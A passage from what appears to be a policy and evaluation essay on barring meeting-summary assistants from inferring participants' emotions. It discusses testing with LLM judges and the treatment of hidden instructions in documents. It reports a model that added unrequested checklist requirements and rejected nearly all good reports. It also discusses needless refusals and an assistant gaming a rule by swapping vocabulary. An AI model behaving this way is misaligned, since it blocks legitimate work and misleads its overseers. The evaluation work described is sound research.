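Priya should also be able to tighten the rule, but existing software makes that difficult. Microsoft lets licensed organizers and presenters turn the AI on or off during a Teams meeting, and an indicator shows the other participants whether it is active. If Priya is an ordinary attendee, she can see the indicator but can't turn the AI on or off herself. She could ask aloud for the assistant to leave something out. But under the Model Spec, quoted text and documents have no authority by default, which protects users from instructions hidden in files.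 Her request would be part of the transcript, so the assistant would treat it as something to summarize.

The developer would have to limit the authority of such requests to the speaker's own feelings and personal matters. Otherwise, Dana could have her interruptions removed by asking aloud.

### Whether to go further than the law

The rule is probably stricter about text than the AI Act, because item 1 forbids an assistant from calling Priya resentful even if it reads only written words.

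A specification can cover less serious harms than the Act does, because a developer that finds the rule too strict can revise it. A vendor could object that lawmakers considered the matter and chose to restrict only biometric data, but the Act sets a minimum for a whole continent and carries very large fines, so they had reason to limit it to the practices that worried them most. Accuracy is also no reason to be more lenient about text, since the students who read transcripts understood speakers less well than those who heard them. A single rule is simpler, too, because the vendor doesn't have to work out whether a label came from Priya's words, a "[sighs]" tag or her voice.

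That argument supports a strict rule for records and shared summaries. It is weaker for a private question about what a phrase can mean, so item 7 allows an answer. The limit "from the words alone" matters in the EU, because readings based on Priya's voice could break the ban even if the assistant presented them as possibilities.

### Testing the rule

A developer needs to know whether the assistant follows the rule and what drawbacks the rule has. To find out, researchers could run the study of real meetings proposed earlier, give the assistant the transcripts, and keep the participants' self-reports for comparison. They would need scripted meetings for rare cases, such as threats and tears.

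The first measure is the number of unsupported emotion labels per summary. People can mark these by hand, as the two linguists did for Ferracane and colleagues. The linguists' markings matched only moderately well, with an agreement score of about 67%, so a third person should settle disagreements. A label counts as unsupported if nobody in the meeting stated the feeling, even if the person's self-report later shows that the assistant guessed correctly.

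Finding no unsupported labels is strong evidence only if the sample is large. If 300 summaries contain none, the true share of summaries with an unsupported label could still be about 1%, or two a year for a team with 200 meetings. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval at roughly 3/n when n trials produce no failures.

The self-reports measure what the rule misses. Suppose 40 participants report a serious worry that the summary leaves out. If 25 of them had voiced it, the assistant broke item 4. The other 15 said nothing, so the assistant left out their worries because it followed the rule. The researchers could then run a version of the assistant that infers freely and count how many of those 15 worries it finds and how many false labels it adds. If a future assistant found nearly all of them with few errors, only the privacy argument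 against inference would remain, and a developer would have to decide whether that was enough.

Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so developers will want a language model to do some of it. Ferracane and colleagues found that automatic detectors struggled with plausible but unstated inferences, which is what most emotion labels are, although more detailed prompts helped. Khairy and colleagues built a judge for meeting answers that is given only the transcript, the question and the answer, so it gets no hints about which answers the researchers expect to fail. On new meetings, 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures, and it caught 81% of the failures. They also planted factual errors in good answers, and the judge detected 91.6% of them. A developer could test a judge on emotion labels in the same way, by adding "reluctantly" or "Priya was resentful" to good summaries.

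The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Asgari and colleagues found that a ten-item checklist caught 84% of flawed chat and meeting summaries, compared with 76% for an open-ended verdict, but it also rejected more good ones. If each item independently rejects 5% of good summaries, only about 60% of them will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). Overall accuracy can hide these errors, as it can with rare emotions. One checklist in their main experiment, which used security reports, rejected nearly everything and was still 89% accurate when nine in ten reports were flawed. Developers should therefore use few items and report separately how many good summaries pass and how many bad ones fail.

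They should also be careful about asking a model to improve the checklist. When Asgari and colleagues did so, the model added requirements that were not in the task, and the share of correct security reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another case, the model deleted an item for being "vague" when it asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. An item asking whether a summary includes every unresolved objection is similarly vague, and it is the item that keeps Marcus's concern from being left out.

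Testing for needless refusals requires a separate set of questions. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used XSTest, a collection of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, to see whether models refuse prompts they should answer. The equivalent for meetings would include "What is Marcus worried about?" and "Was the customer happy with the demo?" where the customer said so. Each question should have a partner whose answer isn't in the transcript, such as "Was Priya happy with the date?"

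Counting apologies is not enough to score the replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines a refusal as a response that doesn't provide the information the user requested. By that definition, telling Dana what Priya said without saying whether she was resentful is a refusal, even though the rule requires it. The classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* had the opposite problem because it counted replies that redirected the user as engaging with the request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four categories, from full refusal to full compliance, so a reply that withholds a label but gives the evidence can fall between the two. A refusal would then be needless if the assistant withheld something the transcript supports. A reply that only refuses should count as a failure even when the assistant was right to withhold the label.

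The assistant might also obey the rule just by changing its vocabulary. If "frustrated" falls from 40 uses per hundred summaries to none while "defensive" rises from 5 to 35, Priya is no better off. A word list would catch some of these substitutes, but it would also flag "defensive coding", a programming practice, and miss "finally agreed". A better check is to show people only the summary and ask what each participant felt. If most readers confidently answer that Priya was resentful, someone should find out which words gave them that idea. Sometimes the words will be Priya's own, in which case there is nothing wrong with the summary.

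An assistant that wrote nothing about anybody would pass the checks for labels and substitutes, so the test must also look for omissions. Khairy and colleagues warn that ordinary automatic judges miss the selective omission of dissenting views. When they scored answers for faithfulness but not completeness, their search found faulty answers at a rate of 5.2% instead of 7.1%.

Finally, the researchers should run the same transcripts with different names, dialects and nationalities. In *From Anger to Joy*, the Llama model associated frustration more with Latin American countries. If an assistant breaks the rule more often when Priya's lines are given to someone named Carlos, the difference would not show in an average over all summaries.

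### Three objections

Users can get around the rule by pasting the transcript into another model, and no specification for one assistant will stop them. But the rule still removes most emotion labels, because most would appear in summaries that the software writes by default, without anyone asking for them. A guess that someone gets privately from a different product also carries less authority than a line in the official summary, and item 7 gives people less reason to go elsewhere. A developer could block some of these workarounds by putting the rule into the underlying model, but the model might then also apply it to novels and film scripts.

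A second complaint is that the rule is paternalistic. The 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that decides for itself what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Dana is an adult, and she wants an answer. But paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and this rule restricts Dana for Priya's. The complaint has more force when Dana would never pass the answer on, because she then loses a direct guess that she might have used kindly and gets only a list of readings in return. That does restrict her, though only slightly if the guess was never worth much.

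The most serious objection is that bland summaries hide real conflict. Item 4 addresses this when people voice their objections, because the summary must include them. The rule helps much less when team members have stopped objecting. An assistant could report that Marcus raised testing time in each of the first four meetings and in none of the last six, since this tracks a topic and anyone can check it, but the department head would still have to ask him why he stopped.
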